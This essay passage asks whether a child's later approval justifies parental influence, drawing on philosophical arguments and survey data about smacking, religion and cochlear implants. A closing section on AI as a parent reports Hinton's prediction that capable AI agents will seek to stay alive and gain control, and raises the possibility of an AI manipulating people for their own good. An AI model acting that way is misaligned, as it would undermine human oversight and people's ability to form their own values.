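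Husak thinks that even a perfect prediction of Billy's later approval would be irrelevant. Billy might grow up too stubborn or too stupid to see the point of vegetables, and his father would still have been right. In his view, the father is justified because the interference is small, health is clearly valuable, the method is likely to work, a four-year-old is badly placed to decide, and a parent is well placed to decide for him. Husak finds it far harder to justify keeping a thirteen-year-old from his friends until he has practised the bassoon. Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, similarly argues that even the best consent-based arguments for paternalism towards competent adults ultimately rest on doing the person good.

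Husak seems right about vegetables, where the benefit is clear and Billy's future opinion adds nothing to the justification. But nobody can show that every child is better off with music than with football, so a well-founded prediction about what this particular girl will come to value gives her mother information that a general list of benefits can't. Such a prediction still works better as the limit Dworkin described than as a permission. The mother should stop if she can't imagine her daughter ever accepting her reasons, but expecting to be thanked is not enough to justify going on.

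The prediction also has to cover the parent's methods. Suppose the mother keeps her daughter practising by falsely saying that the teacher will lose her job if the girl gives up. At thirty, the daughter may endorse the lessons without endorsing the lie, because she doesn't know about it. Under Howard's condition about adequate knowledge, the mother would have to predict what her daughter will think once she finds out. Many parents who are confident that their children will thank them for piano lessons would not be confident about that.

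Some parents could safely predict that their child will later endorse what they did, but only because they are also forming the values by which the child will judge them. This is why Howard rejects even the view that predicted endorsement can justify what a parent does.

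## What if the upbringing itself produced the endorsement?

John Rawls raised this problem with a case of forced conversion. As Howard retells it, a psychiatrist is considering a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will make a patient give up one philosophical belief and adopt another. Afterwards the patient may sincerely approve of both her new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought her approval would have no bearing on whether the psychiatrist was right to treat her.

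Suppose the psychiatrist justifies the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it. If someone asks why she will be glad, he can only answer that he will have treated her. This explains what will cause her approval, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to agree with it. If that were enough to justify the treatment, he could give her any belief at all, as long as the treatment also made her approve.

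The mother at the piano is in a similar position, because the lessons are a large part of why her daughter will come to love music.

### Every value has a cause

Howard thinks Rawls dismisses the patient's approval too quickly. All our values have causes, including our circumstances, our early relationships and our bodies. If having a cause were enough to discredit a value, nobody's approval of anything would count. The patient's lack of choice can't discredit the approval either, at least if the same reasoning is to apply to parents, because children don't choose their education.

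For Howard, it matters how the treatment leads to the approval. If the psychiatrist simply implants the approval, that approval justifies nothing. But the patient may develop new values over time and be able to give reasons for them without mentioning the treatment. The daughter at thirty can explain why she values music by describing what it is like to play a piece well, without mentioning that her mother made her practise.

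This reply justifies piano lessons, but it would also justify some terrible decisions. In a 1962 book, the journalist A. J. Liebling told a supposedly true story about an old man from the Fratellini family of clowns, who went on television in Paris to explain why there were so few good young clowns. When he was a child, he said, "my father, bless him, broke my legs, so that I would walk comically". He added that some people would now disapprove of that.

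The old clown can give reasons for his approval, since he thinks clowning is a fine profession and a clown ought to walk comically. He has apparently held these values for most of his life, and he knows what his father did and why. Still, his father was surely wrong to break his legs, even if he could predict his son's blessing. Howard doesn't think the violence is the most interesting part of the case. The father could have arranged an operation with the same result, and the son's later blessing would be just as poor a defence.

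### When being glad is good evidence

In *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, Harman (2009) starts with a choice she faced between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day that she had. She thinks this was a good reason to believe that she should work, because her future gladness was a sign that things would go better if she did, though it would not itself make working the right choice.

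Harman lists four things that can stop gladness from being a reliable sign:

1. It would be unreasonable, as when a drug makes people happy with choices that ruin them.
2. It would rest on misleading evidence.
3. It would come from love for a particular person.
4. It would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

Her main example is Stevie, a baby born deaf. His parents have to decide whether to give him a cochlear implant, and they can't wait for his opinion, because doctors generally think implants work best before the age of three. If they decide against it, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf man whose friendships, interests and character owe a lot to his deafness. Neither he nor his parents will wish that he had become someone else.

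Harman thinks it would be reasonable for all of them to feel this way, but that their later feelings give the parents no reason to refuse the implant now. The parents will one day love the man Stevie has become. While he is a baby, that man doesn't exist, so they can't yet love Stevie as the man he will become, and that love can't be a reason to bring that man about.

Preferences differ from beliefs in this respect. If I know that I will believe something next year on better evidence, I arguably should believe it now, because the truth won't have changed in the meantime. But the preferences that are reasonable for me can change, because the people I love change and so do I.

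One advantage of Harman's explanation is that it doesn't require us to call the grown child confused or brainwashed. The old clown may reasonably be glad of the life he has had, even though his father should never have broken his legs.

However, her exceptions cover most of the important things parents do. Howard points out that piano lessons, camping trips and even throwing away a tattered security blanket can all affect who a child becomes. If we ignore the child's later gladness in these cases, "you'll be glad I did it" will justify little beyond routine decisions, such as sending a child to bed on time.

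Harman could accept this and tell parents to ask which option is better for the child, which is how she decides Stevie's case. She thinks that deafness limits a person's life in important ways, that deaf culture does not make up for this, and that his parents should therefore choose the implant. Howard and many deaf people don't share this view. Later endorsement was attractive partly because parents could rely on it without first settling such disputes.

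### Comparing both options

Howard thinks the problem with "you'll be glad I did it" is that it considers only one option. If Harman had been choosing between working on her paper and spending the evening with an old friend, she might have been glad either way, so knowing that she would be glad to have worked would not have helped her decide. A parent should therefore use the comparative test, which means predicting what the child would reasonably think under each available option.

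Howard uses the idea of an adaptive preference, from the philosopher Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes*, to explain what is wrong with the clown's approval. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms, without noticing, to fit a reduced set of options. Some other philosophers call a preference adaptive only if it is for something worse, or if oppression produced it. Howard prefers Elster's version because it doesn't assume that walking comically is worse than walking normally, a claim the Fratellini father would deny.

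The father has to admit that breaking his son's legs will leave the boy with far fewer options, since the purpose is to make him become a clown rather than whatever he likes. The father therefore can't tell in advance whether his son's approval will be a real judgement or just a way of living with something the boy can't change. He should leave the boy's legs alone, because his son will probably be glad of that too, and there will be no similar reason to doubt that approval.

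Howard thinks Stevie's mother is in a different position. She can reasonably believe that a deaf person without an implant can pursue as wide a range of worthwhile lives as a person with one. Stevie will face extra hardships without the implant, but many of them will come from how other people treat him. His mother therefore has little reason to suspect that his gladness at not having it would be adaptive. But if she chooses the implant, he will reasonably be glad of that as well.

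Howard discusses only the clown and Stevie. The table extends the test to the churchgoing couple's daughter, and to teaching a child to read.

| Decision | Child's likely view if the parents do it | Child's likely view if they don't | What the test recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the boy's legs | Glad, but perhaps only because he has few other options | Glad, with good reason | Leave his legs alone |
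| Give Stevie an implant | Glad, with good reason | Glad, with good reason | No answer |
| Raise the daughter in the church, with friends and schooling outside it | Glad, with good reason | Glad, with good reason | No answer |
| Raise her in the church and keep her away from outsiders | Glad, but perhaps only because she knows little else | Glad, with good reason | Let her meet outsiders |
| Teach a child to read | Glad, with good reason | Sorry, with good reason | Teach the child |

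Howard's final formula is stricter than the reasoning about the clown. It justifies a decision if the parent can reasonably predict that the child will reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the opposite. Reading fits this formula well, but the clown case doesn't, as Howard acknowledges in a footnote. The boy will be glad if his father leaves his legs alone, but if his father breaks them, he will grow up to be glad of that instead. Because he would regret neither decision, the formula can't justify leaving his legs alone.

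The verdict on the father rests instead on a weaker rule. If parents can trust their child's approval of one option but not of another, they should prefer the first. The same rule explains why the couple should let their daughter meet outsiders. To use it, we have to decide which approvals are suspect, and that depends on which lost options matter.

Every upbringing closes some options. Even a Fratellini whose legs were never broken can't be quite the clown his father was, though the boy with broken legs clearly loses more. But the couple might argue, much as Stevie's mother does, that a life inside their church contains everything worthwhile, so they are not depriving their daughter of anything. Howard allows the mother's argument because she thinks it is a reasonable view of deafness. The couple and their critics disagree about whether the couple's view of the outside world is equally reasonable.

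### When the child would be glad either way

Howard thinks the comparison often gives no clear answer. This seems especially likely when parents are forming a child's values, as with the girl who would be grateful either for a childhood full of music or for one without it.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in law. One way to evaluate a law is to ask whether it makes people better off by their own standards. They argue that this test gives no single answer when a decision leads to a transformative experience, since people might be happy whichever way the decision went. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such an experience teaches people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and changes features such as their core preferences and goals. Paul and Sunstein suggest that looking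 at people's welfare might settle these cases, but recognise serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. For parents, looking at welfare again means deciding what is good for the child.

Harman shows that parents can still go wrong even if the child would be glad either way. She imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. Whether the girl has one now or waits until her twenties, she will love whichever child she has and be glad of her choice. She should still wait, because her life will go much better if she does. Howard also thinks the parents can go wrong, and says they have to keep deliberating on other grounds.

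Asking which choice would make someone gladder doesn't help either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is only just managing. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Yet Mary would be gladder about the worse decision, because if she had the baby she would find the thought of life without it unbearable, whereas she would be only mildly glad to have decided against it. In the same way, a daughter of the strict church might thank her parents more passionately than a daughter of easy-going parents would, simply because her upbringing was more intense.

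The philosopher Richard Pettigrew deals with changing values differently. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and argues that someone making a major decision should give weight to the values of each. Pettigrew is writing about adults who choose for themselves. If we extend his idea to parents, the child's present wishes also count, which matters in some cases. The Fratellini boy presumably wanted to keep his legs intact, so his father should consider that wish as well as the boy's later blessing. But Pettigrew doesn't say exactly how much weight each self should get, so we can't use his view to work out whether a seven-year-old's hatred of the piano outweighs her later love of it. It helps even less with Stevie, who as a baby has no view of deafness.

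### Did the approval come about in the right way?

Another approach is to examine how the child came to approve, without comparing different childhoods. Chwang needs something like this to defend subsequent consent. He imagines a mad scientist who does things to bystanders and brainwashes them into consenting afterwards. Their consent obviously shouldn't count. But cult members teach their children values that make them accept the cult's restrictions. Ordinary parents do something similar when they teach children to value self-discipline and then insist on homework.

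Chwang first suggests treating brainwashing as a change of mind, in which the earlier opinion counts for more. This works for Rawls's patient, who had a belief before the psychiatrist replaced it. Chwang recognises that it doesn't work for most children, because they had no earlier opinion about their upbringing.

He also suggests that only some causal routes to consent are legitimate. Brainwashing is illegitimate because it produces consent by bypassing the person's rational processes. When someone pulls a man back from an unsafe bridge, by contrast, the man still uses his own judgement to decide whether he minds. Chwang adds that the problem isn't special to subsequent consent, because consent produced by brainwashing wouldn't count before an act either.

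He doesn't say in detail which routes are legitimate, and leaves that for later work. His remark about rational processes is close to a bypassing account of manipulation, and it has the same difficulty with small children, who don't yet have much reasoning to bypass.

The clown is another problem for this approach. His father broke his legs but may not have interfered with his reasoning. The boy could have grown up and concluded, after careful thought, that clowning suited him very well. If the only illegitimate ways of producing approval are those that bypass a person's reasoning, the clown's approval may well be legitimate. To explain why it justifies nothing, Chwang would need to account for the options the father took away, as Howard does.

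### What would the child choose, knowing the alternatives?

Nicholas Humphrey proposed a test for teaching belief systems to children that doesn't depend on what the children actually come to approve of. Under this test, it is wrong to teach a child a belief system if she will end up with beliefs she probably wouldn't have chosen had she known the alternatives. A stricter version allows parents to teach it only if they know she would have chosen it even with that knowledge.

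Humphrey's most striking evidence comes from the Amish. Young Amish men refused to serve in the American armed forces, and the government usually let them work on their family farms instead. During the Vietnam War, it sent a growing number of them to work in public hospitals for two years. Many then decided not to go home. Amish leaders were so worried that they negotiated an agreement to send future draftees to Amish-run farms.

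This shows that some people approve of their upbringing only as long as they know little else. But Humphrey admits this is a weak test, because the men were nearly grown up before they saw the alternatives. Two years among non-Amish people can also change a man's values, so we can't assume that those who left had discovered what they wanted all along.

The test works best when an upbringing depends on a factual mistake. In 1995, climbers in Peru found the frozen body of a girl of about thirteen whom Inca priests had sacrificed to the mountain gods about 500 years earlier. Humphrey grants that she may have been proud to be chosen. But he thinks her pride could not justify killing her, because she would not have agreed to die if she had known what we know about the world.

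The test is much harder to apply to values. Suppose we ask whether the couple's daughter would choose their church if she knew about every other way of living. The woman she is now would judge the alternatives by values she learned in the church, while a woman who had grown up with all the alternatives would judge by whatever values that childhood gave her. Humphrey has the second woman in mind, although he accepts that nobody will ever have such a completely free choice. It is unclear why the daughter's upbringing should depend on the preferences of a woman she never became and may not be able to identify with.

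The stricter version would also rule out too much. Parents can't know whether a child who had met every moral outlook would still choose theirs, and they can't put off moral teaching until they find out. Humphrey thinks science, and perhaps only science, passes his test, because people who understand it almost never return to superstition. He gives no figures for this, and learning science doesn't settle how someone should live. Many people accept scientific findings and also follow a religion.

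In a more modest but useful version, parents let their daughter meet people who live differently and see whether she still wants what they taught her. This allows their influence to fail, though it can't show what she would have chosen without it. Humphrey's strongest complaint about closed communities is that they teach people to avoid anything that might change their minds, so believers keep themselves in.

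### Is the standard circular?

Suppose a parent says that an upbringing wasn't manipulative because the child later endorsed it, and a critic replies that manipulation can produce endorsement too. If the parent then says that endorsement counts only when manipulation didn't produce it, we can't use the endorsement to find out whether the parent manipulated the child. We would have to know that already to tell whether the endorsement counts.

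This objection seems decisive against using later endorsement to identify manipulation. But once we know how parents influenced a child, the child's later view might still help us judge how serious any wrong was. Consent to surgery is similar. A patient's consent counts only if nobody tricked her into giving it, but it still matters because we can usually find out whether the surgeon lied without asking whether she consented.

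The accounts of manipulation disagree about many upbringings. Suppose the couple's daughter is devout at thirty and thanks her parents for warning her about hell. By Noggle's standard, her parents did not manipulate her, so her thanks can count. On Renzo's account, there is a good case that they did, and if so, her thanks count for little. We therefore can't use her thanks to decide which account is right.

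Howard and Humphrey partly avoid circularity, because we can ask what options a child had, or which alternatives she knew about, without using the word "manipulation". But we then have to judge which options were important, or which values she should bring to the choice. These judgements aren't circular, but later endorsement was supposed to make such judgements about a good upbringing unnecessary.

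Howard's condition that the child must have adequate knowledge would rule out many lies, such as the invented threat to the piano teacher's job. But the old clown already knows everything his father did. Telling people the truth about their upbringing corrects their mistakes about it but leaves them with the values it gave them.

### What endorsement can still do

Later endorsement is most informative when the child would judge by much the same standard whatever the parents decided. A boy who never learns to swim will still want not to drown, and a girl who never learns to read will still want to be able to read her letters. If parents expect that a child would be glad to have had such lessons and sorry to have missed them, they have good evidence that the lessons are worthwhile. The child's expected approval is weaker evidence for lessons that teach the child to care about something new,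 because those lessons change the standard the child judges by.

A child's predictable regret is usually better evidence about an upbringing than predictable approval. An upbringing tends to teach the values that support it, so a child who rejects it does so despite that influence. Suppose a father makes his daughter train as a gymnast for five hours a day and teaches her to value medals above everything. If he can foresee that she will still think the training was a mistake, he has a strong reason to stop. If he foresees that she will approve, that doesn't justify the training, because he taught her the values she will judge it by.

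Regret should count against an option only if there is another that the child wouldn't reasonably regret. Howard's example of someone who would be sorry either way is Milo, the bored boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who longs to be out of school when he is there and longs to be there when he is out. If regret always ruled out a decision, Milo's parents could neither send him to school nor keep him at home.

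Regret may also mislead. Harman considers the principle that people should do something if they would be glad to have done it and would regret not doing it. She has shown that love can make it reasonable to be glad of a wrong decision, so she asks, but doesn't settle, whether some aversion could make it reasonable to regret a right one. She considers torture, but finds it hard to think of a case in which undergoing it would be best for someone and yet reasonable for them to regret. A mother who underwent torture because it was the only way to save her child, for instance, presumably wouldn't regret it.

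Other people can produce regret too. After a bitter divorce, a mother might teach her son to resent everything his father did for him. Even if the father can predict this resentment, it is no reason for him to stop taking the boy swimming. So parents who use the veto still have to ask where the regret would come from, although they have less reason to worry about having produced it themselves.

The veto is close to the limit Dworkin originally had in mind for parents' power. It would not have stopped the Fratellini father, who could have correctly predicted that his son would bless him.

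## What do grown children say about how they were raised?

The old clown blessed his father, but we can learn little from one man about how people usually judge their upbringing. If later approval is evidence of good treatment, people whose parents treated them well should approve of their upbringing more often than people whose parents treated them badly. The closest we have to a test of this is asking adults about smacking, religion and medical decisions made when they were young.

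### Adults whose parents hit them

Gagné, Tourigny and colleagues surveyed 1,000 adults in Quebec by telephone for *Predictors of Adult Attitudes Toward Corporal Punishment of Children* (2007). About two-thirds remembered their parents spanking them, and the more spanking people remembered, the more they approved of it. Most respondents endorsed spanking while accepting that it can harm children, but those who had suffered severe violence or psychological abuse were less supportive.

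Approval rose with the amount of smacking and fell with its severity. We would expect approval to fall with severity if people's judgments depend on how their parents treated them. The rise with amount is harder to explain that way, since there is little sign that more smacking does a child more good. It may reflect familiarity, or age, because older people were more in favour and probably grew up when smacking was more common. People who approve of smacking may also be more likely to remember being smacked.

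Other surveys have found the same link. *The intergenerational transmission of attitudes towards corporal punishment* (Schwartz, 1998) surveyed 399 university students. Those whose parents had hit them were more accepting of physical punishment, as were those who thought their parents had been justified. In Britain, YouGov found that parents who had been physically punished as children were twice as likely to punish their own children that way.

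Still, many children who are hit do not come to approve of it. In *Associations between spanking beliefs and reported spanking among adolescents-parent/caregiver dyads*, a study of 1,000 Canadian teenagers and their parents, 46% of the teenagers said their parents had spanked them, but only 22% agreed that spanking is a normal part of parenting. Even if everyone who agreed had been spanked, more than half of the spanked teenagers did not agree.

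These surveys mostly ask about smacking in general, and someone can think it acceptable in general but believe her own father went too far. Interviews with mothers in the Dominican Republic, reported in *Adverse childhood experiences and use of corporal punishment among women*, come closer to measuring later endorsement. Twenty of the mothers had received corporal punishment as children, and nine of them now used it. Seven of the nine thought their own punishment had been warranted, and two thought it excessive but hit their children anyway. Another mother, who did not hit her child, thanked her own mother for being heavy-handed, saying "thanks to that, I am who I am". Harman distrusts this kind of gratitude because it comes from being unable to wish oneself a different person. Other women gave better reasons, such as having been hit only once or twice, or only where it did no harm.

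People's judgments also depend on when they are asked. According to Nation.Cymru, polling for the children's charity NSPCC found that 82% of British 18- to 24-year-olds thought it unacceptable for a parent to use any force against a child, up from 64% in 2023. Many of those in the later poll were already adults in 2023, so their childhoods were already over by then. The wording of the question also affects the answers. Of the 747 parents in *Latent profiles of parental discipline in Singapore*, about 22% called physical punishment always or mostly acceptable, yet 47% opposed banning it at home.

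### Keeping or leaving a religion

*Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 36,908 American adults. Of these, 56% still identified with their childhood religion and 35% had changed. The other 9% had mostly grown up without a religion and still had none. About two in three people who grew up in a religion have kept it, and most of those who leave do so by age 30.

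In these figures, a move from one Protestant denomination to another counts as staying. If the churchgoing couple's daughter left their strict church for a relaxed Methodist one, she would be counted as having kept her childhood religion.

A follow-up survey asked 8,937 adults why they had stayed in or left their childhood religion. Of those who had stayed, 64% said that believing the religion's teachings was an extremely or very important reason, 61% said the same of its meeting their spiritual needs, and 39% said the same of familiarity. Of those who had left, 46% cited no longer believing the teachings, 38% said they had gradually drifted away, and 32% cited scandals involving religious leaders. Hardly any of these reasons concern the parents, and a woman who believes everything her church teaches can still think her parents were wrong to frighten her with hell.

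People's memories of their religious childhoods predict much better whether they stay:

| Childhood experience of religion | Same religion now | Different religion | No religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive | 84% | 6% | 10% |
| Mostly negative | 24% | 7% | 69% |

Alper and colleagues point out that people who leave a religion may come to look back on it more negatively, so this may be weaker evidence than it seems that endorsement tracks good treatment. The intensity of the upbringing also predicts staying, with 82% of those from highly religious homes having kept the religion, compared with 47% of those from the least religious homes. This could be because highly religious homes teach the faith better or because they leave less room for anything else.

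The Amish are an extreme case. Cory Anderson, a demographer interviewed by Penn State, used records covering roughly 90% of the Amish population to estimate that about 85% of people born Amish remain. He also found that only 154 outsiders had joined in the past 70 or 80 years. The two figures are not quite comparable, because learning the language and customs as an adult is hard. Even so, when most people raised in a way of life approve of it and almost nobody else chooses it, much of that approval comes from upbringing.

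Retention also varies among the Amish. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) reports that in one Ohio settlement, the share of adult children leaving the church fell from about 30% of those born around 1928 to 5% of those born around 1967. According to MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, fewer than 6% of children leave the most traditional groups, compared with about half in the most progressive ones. The researcher Donald Kraybill explains that conservative families live in more secluded places, where the outside world seems distant and intimidating, while the children of progressive families have less to change if they leave. If he is right, the difference reflects how hard it is to leave more than how good the children's upbringing was.

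The Amish shun only people who leave after baptism, according to Elizabethtown College's *Church Discipline*. Members may not eat at the same table as a shunned person or accept rides or goods from them. Expulsion can mean lifelong estrangement from family and friends, though anyone who confesses and reforms may return. Someone who leaves before baptism avoids all this but still has to find work with little schooling. So a young person's decision to join is better evidence that they endorse their upbringing than a forty-year-old's decision to stay.

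People who leave the community they grew up in do not always regret being raised there. Peaceful Societies describes a 2006 survey by Paul Nisley of former Amish people who had gone on to higher education. Many treasured their background but would not go back. Melvin Mullet, quoted in Amish America's *Can Amish leave and come back?*, misses how everyone helped when something happened to a family, but thinks his lack of formal schooling has held him back. A survey that recorded only whether he had left would miss both opinions.

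### Implants chosen by parents

Cochlear implants are a better test in one respect, because adults can judge a single decision their parents made on a known date. Gregory's *Cochlear implants* describes interviews with 29 British teenagers, most of whom had used an implant for at least seven years. None of those who had received one when young criticised their parents for deciding without them, and several were grateful.

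Adults seem just as positive. *Young Adults with CI Matter* (2024), from CIICA, an international network for cochlear implant users and professionals, covers 105 adults in 25 countries who received implants before they were 18. Of the 84 who rated their implants, 82 were satisfied. However, someone can be satisfied with an implant without thinking their parents were right to choose it.

In *First generation CI recipients*, researchers in Germany interviewed 14 people about their own decision to have a cochlear implant. All 14 thought the decision had been right, including one who had gained no useful hearing and no longer used the device, so approving of the decision did not mean the implant had worked. That person may have been distinguishing between a good decision and a good result, as Howard does with the slot machine. Or people may be reluctant to call a major operation a mistake.

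Surveys of cochlear implant users rarely include people who have given them up. Killan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Time course from cochlear implant surgery to non-use for congenitally deaf recipients*, searched the records of one English hospital service and identified 17 people, deaf from birth, who had stopped using implants they received as children. Half had used them for at least eight and a half years before stopping, and all relied mainly on sign or gesture. An earlier review of 100 recipients elsewhere found no non-users, but it left out patients who had lost touch with the clinic. All 17 people in the English study had received their implants by 2006, so giving them up may have become rarer since.

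In *Cochlear implant nonuse*, Salehomoum (2020) interviewed 11 adults who had stopped using their implants. They stopped mainly because the implants had given them limited hearing and because they had come to identify as deaf. Their change of identity is like Harman's example of Stevie, a deaf baby who would probably grow up glad of his parents' decision whether or not they chose an implant. To apply Howard's comparative test to Stevie, we would also need to ask deaf adults whose parents had decided against an implant, and none of these studies did.

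### How well do people remember?

How well adults can judge their upbringing is limited by how accurately they remember it. *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment* (Baldwin, Reuben and colleagues, 2019) combined 16 studies with a total of 25,471 people. Each study included information about maltreatment collected during childhood, such as child protection records or interviews with parents, and the same people's later accounts of what had happened to them.

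Evidence gathered during childhood and adults' later reports often identified different people as maltreated. On average, 52% of those with evidence from childhood did not report maltreatment later, and 56% of those who reported it had no such evidence.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

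A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters because most children are not maltreated, so two sources will often agree on "no" by luck. For instance, if chance would produce 70% agreement, 76% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.2. Across the 16 studies, kappa was 0.19.

Agreement was far better for clear-cut events. In one of the studies, kappa was 0.83 for losing a parent through death, separation or removal from home, but 0.09 for emotional abuse and neglect. This suggests that asking adults may be an unreliable way to learn about guilt trips and withdrawn affection.

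This doesn't mean that half of the adults were wrong. Officials never hear about much of what happens in families, so an adult may correctly report abuse that nobody recorded. Others may remember abuse but prefer not to tell an interviewer. The figures also vary between studies. *Agreement between retrospective and prospective assessments of childhood abuse revisited*, which reanalysed one group followed from childhood, found kappas of 0.35 to 0.64.

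Baldwin and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may remember events too kindly and depressed people too harshly. They also mention that people may revise a memory after someone tells them that what happened was not abusive. Parents are well placed to prompt such revisions. If a father says for twenty years that he only ever gave his son "a little tap", the son may come to remember it that way and forgive him on that basis.

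All this evidence concerns maltreatment. We know less about how accurately people remember ordinary pressure, such as being made to practice the piano, because nobody keeps official records of it to compare with their memories. But nothing here suggests that they remember it better than maltreatment.

### How much can parents produce?

Parents can produce a child's later approval only so far as they have power over the child's values.

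Twin studies estimate how much genes and growing up in the same home each contribute to the differences between people. They compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. The genetic share is roughly twice the gap between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations. The share due to growing up in the same home is roughly twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one.

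In 2005 Laura Koenig and colleagues asked 273 pairs of male twins, aged 33 on average, how religious they were. They estimated that genes explained 44% of the differences between the men and the home they grew up in explained 18%. When the same men described how religious they had been while growing up, the figures were 12% for genes and 56% for the home. The family's influence on devotion seems to fade once children can decide for themselves whether to go to church. But twin studies find that which religion people belong to depends mainly on upbringing.

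Political attitudes show a similar pattern. Peter Hatemi and colleagues reported in 2009 that the family environment explained much of the variation in teenagers' political attitudes, but that genetic differences began to matter around the age when people leave home. Adoptive parents don't pass on their genes, so studying adoptive families provides a separate check. In 2021, Emily Willoughby and colleagues studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30, and still found some parental influence on political orientation. For personality traits such as extraversion, twin and adoption studies generally find that sharing a home has almost no lasting effect.

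So ordinary parents probably can't make their children grow up to endorse whatever the parents want. If a daughter loves music at thirty, her mother's genes may have contributed as much as her mother's rules, which would make her love of music less suspect. It would also make that love weaker evidence for the lessons, since she might have come to love music without them.

These estimates apply to the range of families sampled, few of which are as closed as the strictest Amish. The home may explain little of the variation among ordinary families but still have a large influence when parents control whom a child meets. Twins can also react differently to the same parents, and the method does not count those differences as an effect of the home.

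### Who is missing from the surveys?

People who are angry with their parents may not want to spend an hour talking about them. Gregory's team invited 128 teenagers, of whom 33 agreed and 29 took part. None of the 29 resented the decision, but we don't know how the other 99 felt. Even if the 29 had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with as many as one teenager in ten feeling resentful. CIICA recruited through organisations for implant users, which people who no longer wear their processors have little reason to join.

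Studies that need both a parent and a child to take part, like the Canadian one on spanking, are likely to miss families in which the two no longer speak. General surveys usually miss people who are in prison or homeless, and only 14% of the people approached for one such survey, *The prevalence of child maltreatment in Australia*, completed the interview.

The bias can also make parents look worse, because people with a grievance may be keener to answer a survey about childhood than people whose childhood was uneventful. But when researchers find participants through a church, a clinic or the parents themselves, the most estranged children are probably the least likely to take part, so the share who are grateful will look too high.

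### Do endorsement and regret deserve the same weight?

When most people approve of their upbringing regardless of how their parents treated them, disapproval is more informative than approval. Suppose that 95% of people with good upbringings approve of them, and so do 75% of people with bad ones. Approval is then only about 1.3 times as likely after a good upbringing as after a bad one, so it is very weak evidence that an upbringing was good. Disapproval is five times as likely after a bad upbringing (25% compared with 5%), so it is much stronger evidence that an upbringing was bad.

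Pew's figures on religion show a similar but less lopsided pattern. People with a mostly positive childhood experience are 3.5 times as likely to stay in their religion as people with a mostly negative one, who are 4.75 times as likely to leave. Both ratios are probably too high, because people rated their childhoods after they had stayed or left.

Regret remains the more informative answer only if few people with good upbringings express it. If depression, a family quarrel or a change in public opinion raised the share who do from 5% to 15%, regret would be only 1.7 times as likely after a bad upbringing as after a good one. The British polling on smacking suggests that public opinion can shift that much in a couple of years.

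Regret therefore deserves more weight than endorsement, but it isn't enough to conclude that a parent was manipulative without looking at what the parent did. Endorsement deserves a little more weight when the person could easily have left the community and knew other ways of living, as with an Amish teenager from a progressive family. In both cases, it helps to ask for specifics. Adults' memories agree only weakly with records on general impressions such as "My childhood was cold", but other people can confirm an event such as "my mother sent me to live with my aunt when I was nine".

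## Is a more capable AI in the position of a parent?

Like a parent, an AI that knows far more than the people who talk to it could help form the values they later use to judge it. Some people recommend the parent as a model for such an AI. If the comparison holds, an AI might claim some of the freedom parents have, including that of steering people towards goals they did not choose.

### Who makes the comparison, and why

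The best-known proposal comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. In August 2025, he told a conference in Las Vegas that companies should give AI models "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton expects any capable AI agent to acquire the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control, and he doubts that people can keep dominating it. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him as calling an AI that parents people "the only good outcome".

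Hinton has repeated the idea since. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that he urged it at a New York summit, setting off an argument among cognitive scientists about whether AI is a new kind of entity or a prediction tool. In October 2026 he spoke at a science festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) describes his alternative to an obedient assistant as a mother programmed to care for a helpless baby. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) adds that he wondered whether a protective disposition would last in a system that can rewrite its own code. In 2025 he had argued that most AI mothers would keep the instinct because they would not want people to die. That is plausible if they already have the instinct. But in Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026), Hinton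 says that today's AIs are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal they are given, not with people's well-being.

Critics doubt that anyone could build such an instinct. The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that maternal feeling in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. TechCentral.ie agrees and suggests that people use the mother metaphor because they have no good engineering way to control AI. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes researchers who agree with Thagard but think biochemistry is only part of the problem, because a machine that simulates emotion does so strategically.

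Hinton's proposal concerns care and control. Even if developers could build an AI that cared like a mother, this would not settle how it may influence people. A mother who gets up whenever her baby cries still decides what language he will speak and whom he will meet. The churchgoing couple warn their daughter about hell because they love her. An AI could likewise care deeply about people and manipulate them for what it believed was their own good.

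Another version of the comparison does address influence. An essayist on AI chose the parent as a better metaphor than an oracle or a genie, which might comply with harmful requests. Good parents want their child to become independent. They let her make small mistakes, withdraw their help as she becomes more competent, and respect values that differ from their own. The essayist hopes people could hand some decisions to AI while becoming more able to run their own lives.

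People more often think of the AI as the child. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, for instance, suggests that parents, babysitters and preschool teachers could help align AI with human goals. The essayist rejects this picture because children replace their parents, and AI should not replace humanity. But the essay describes parents at their best. Real parents also lie, sulk and keep outsiders away, and comparing AI to a parent could excuse an AI that did the same.

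### Adults already have values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a young child as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent. Her parents can't just ask what sort of person she wants to be and respect the answer, because there may not be one.

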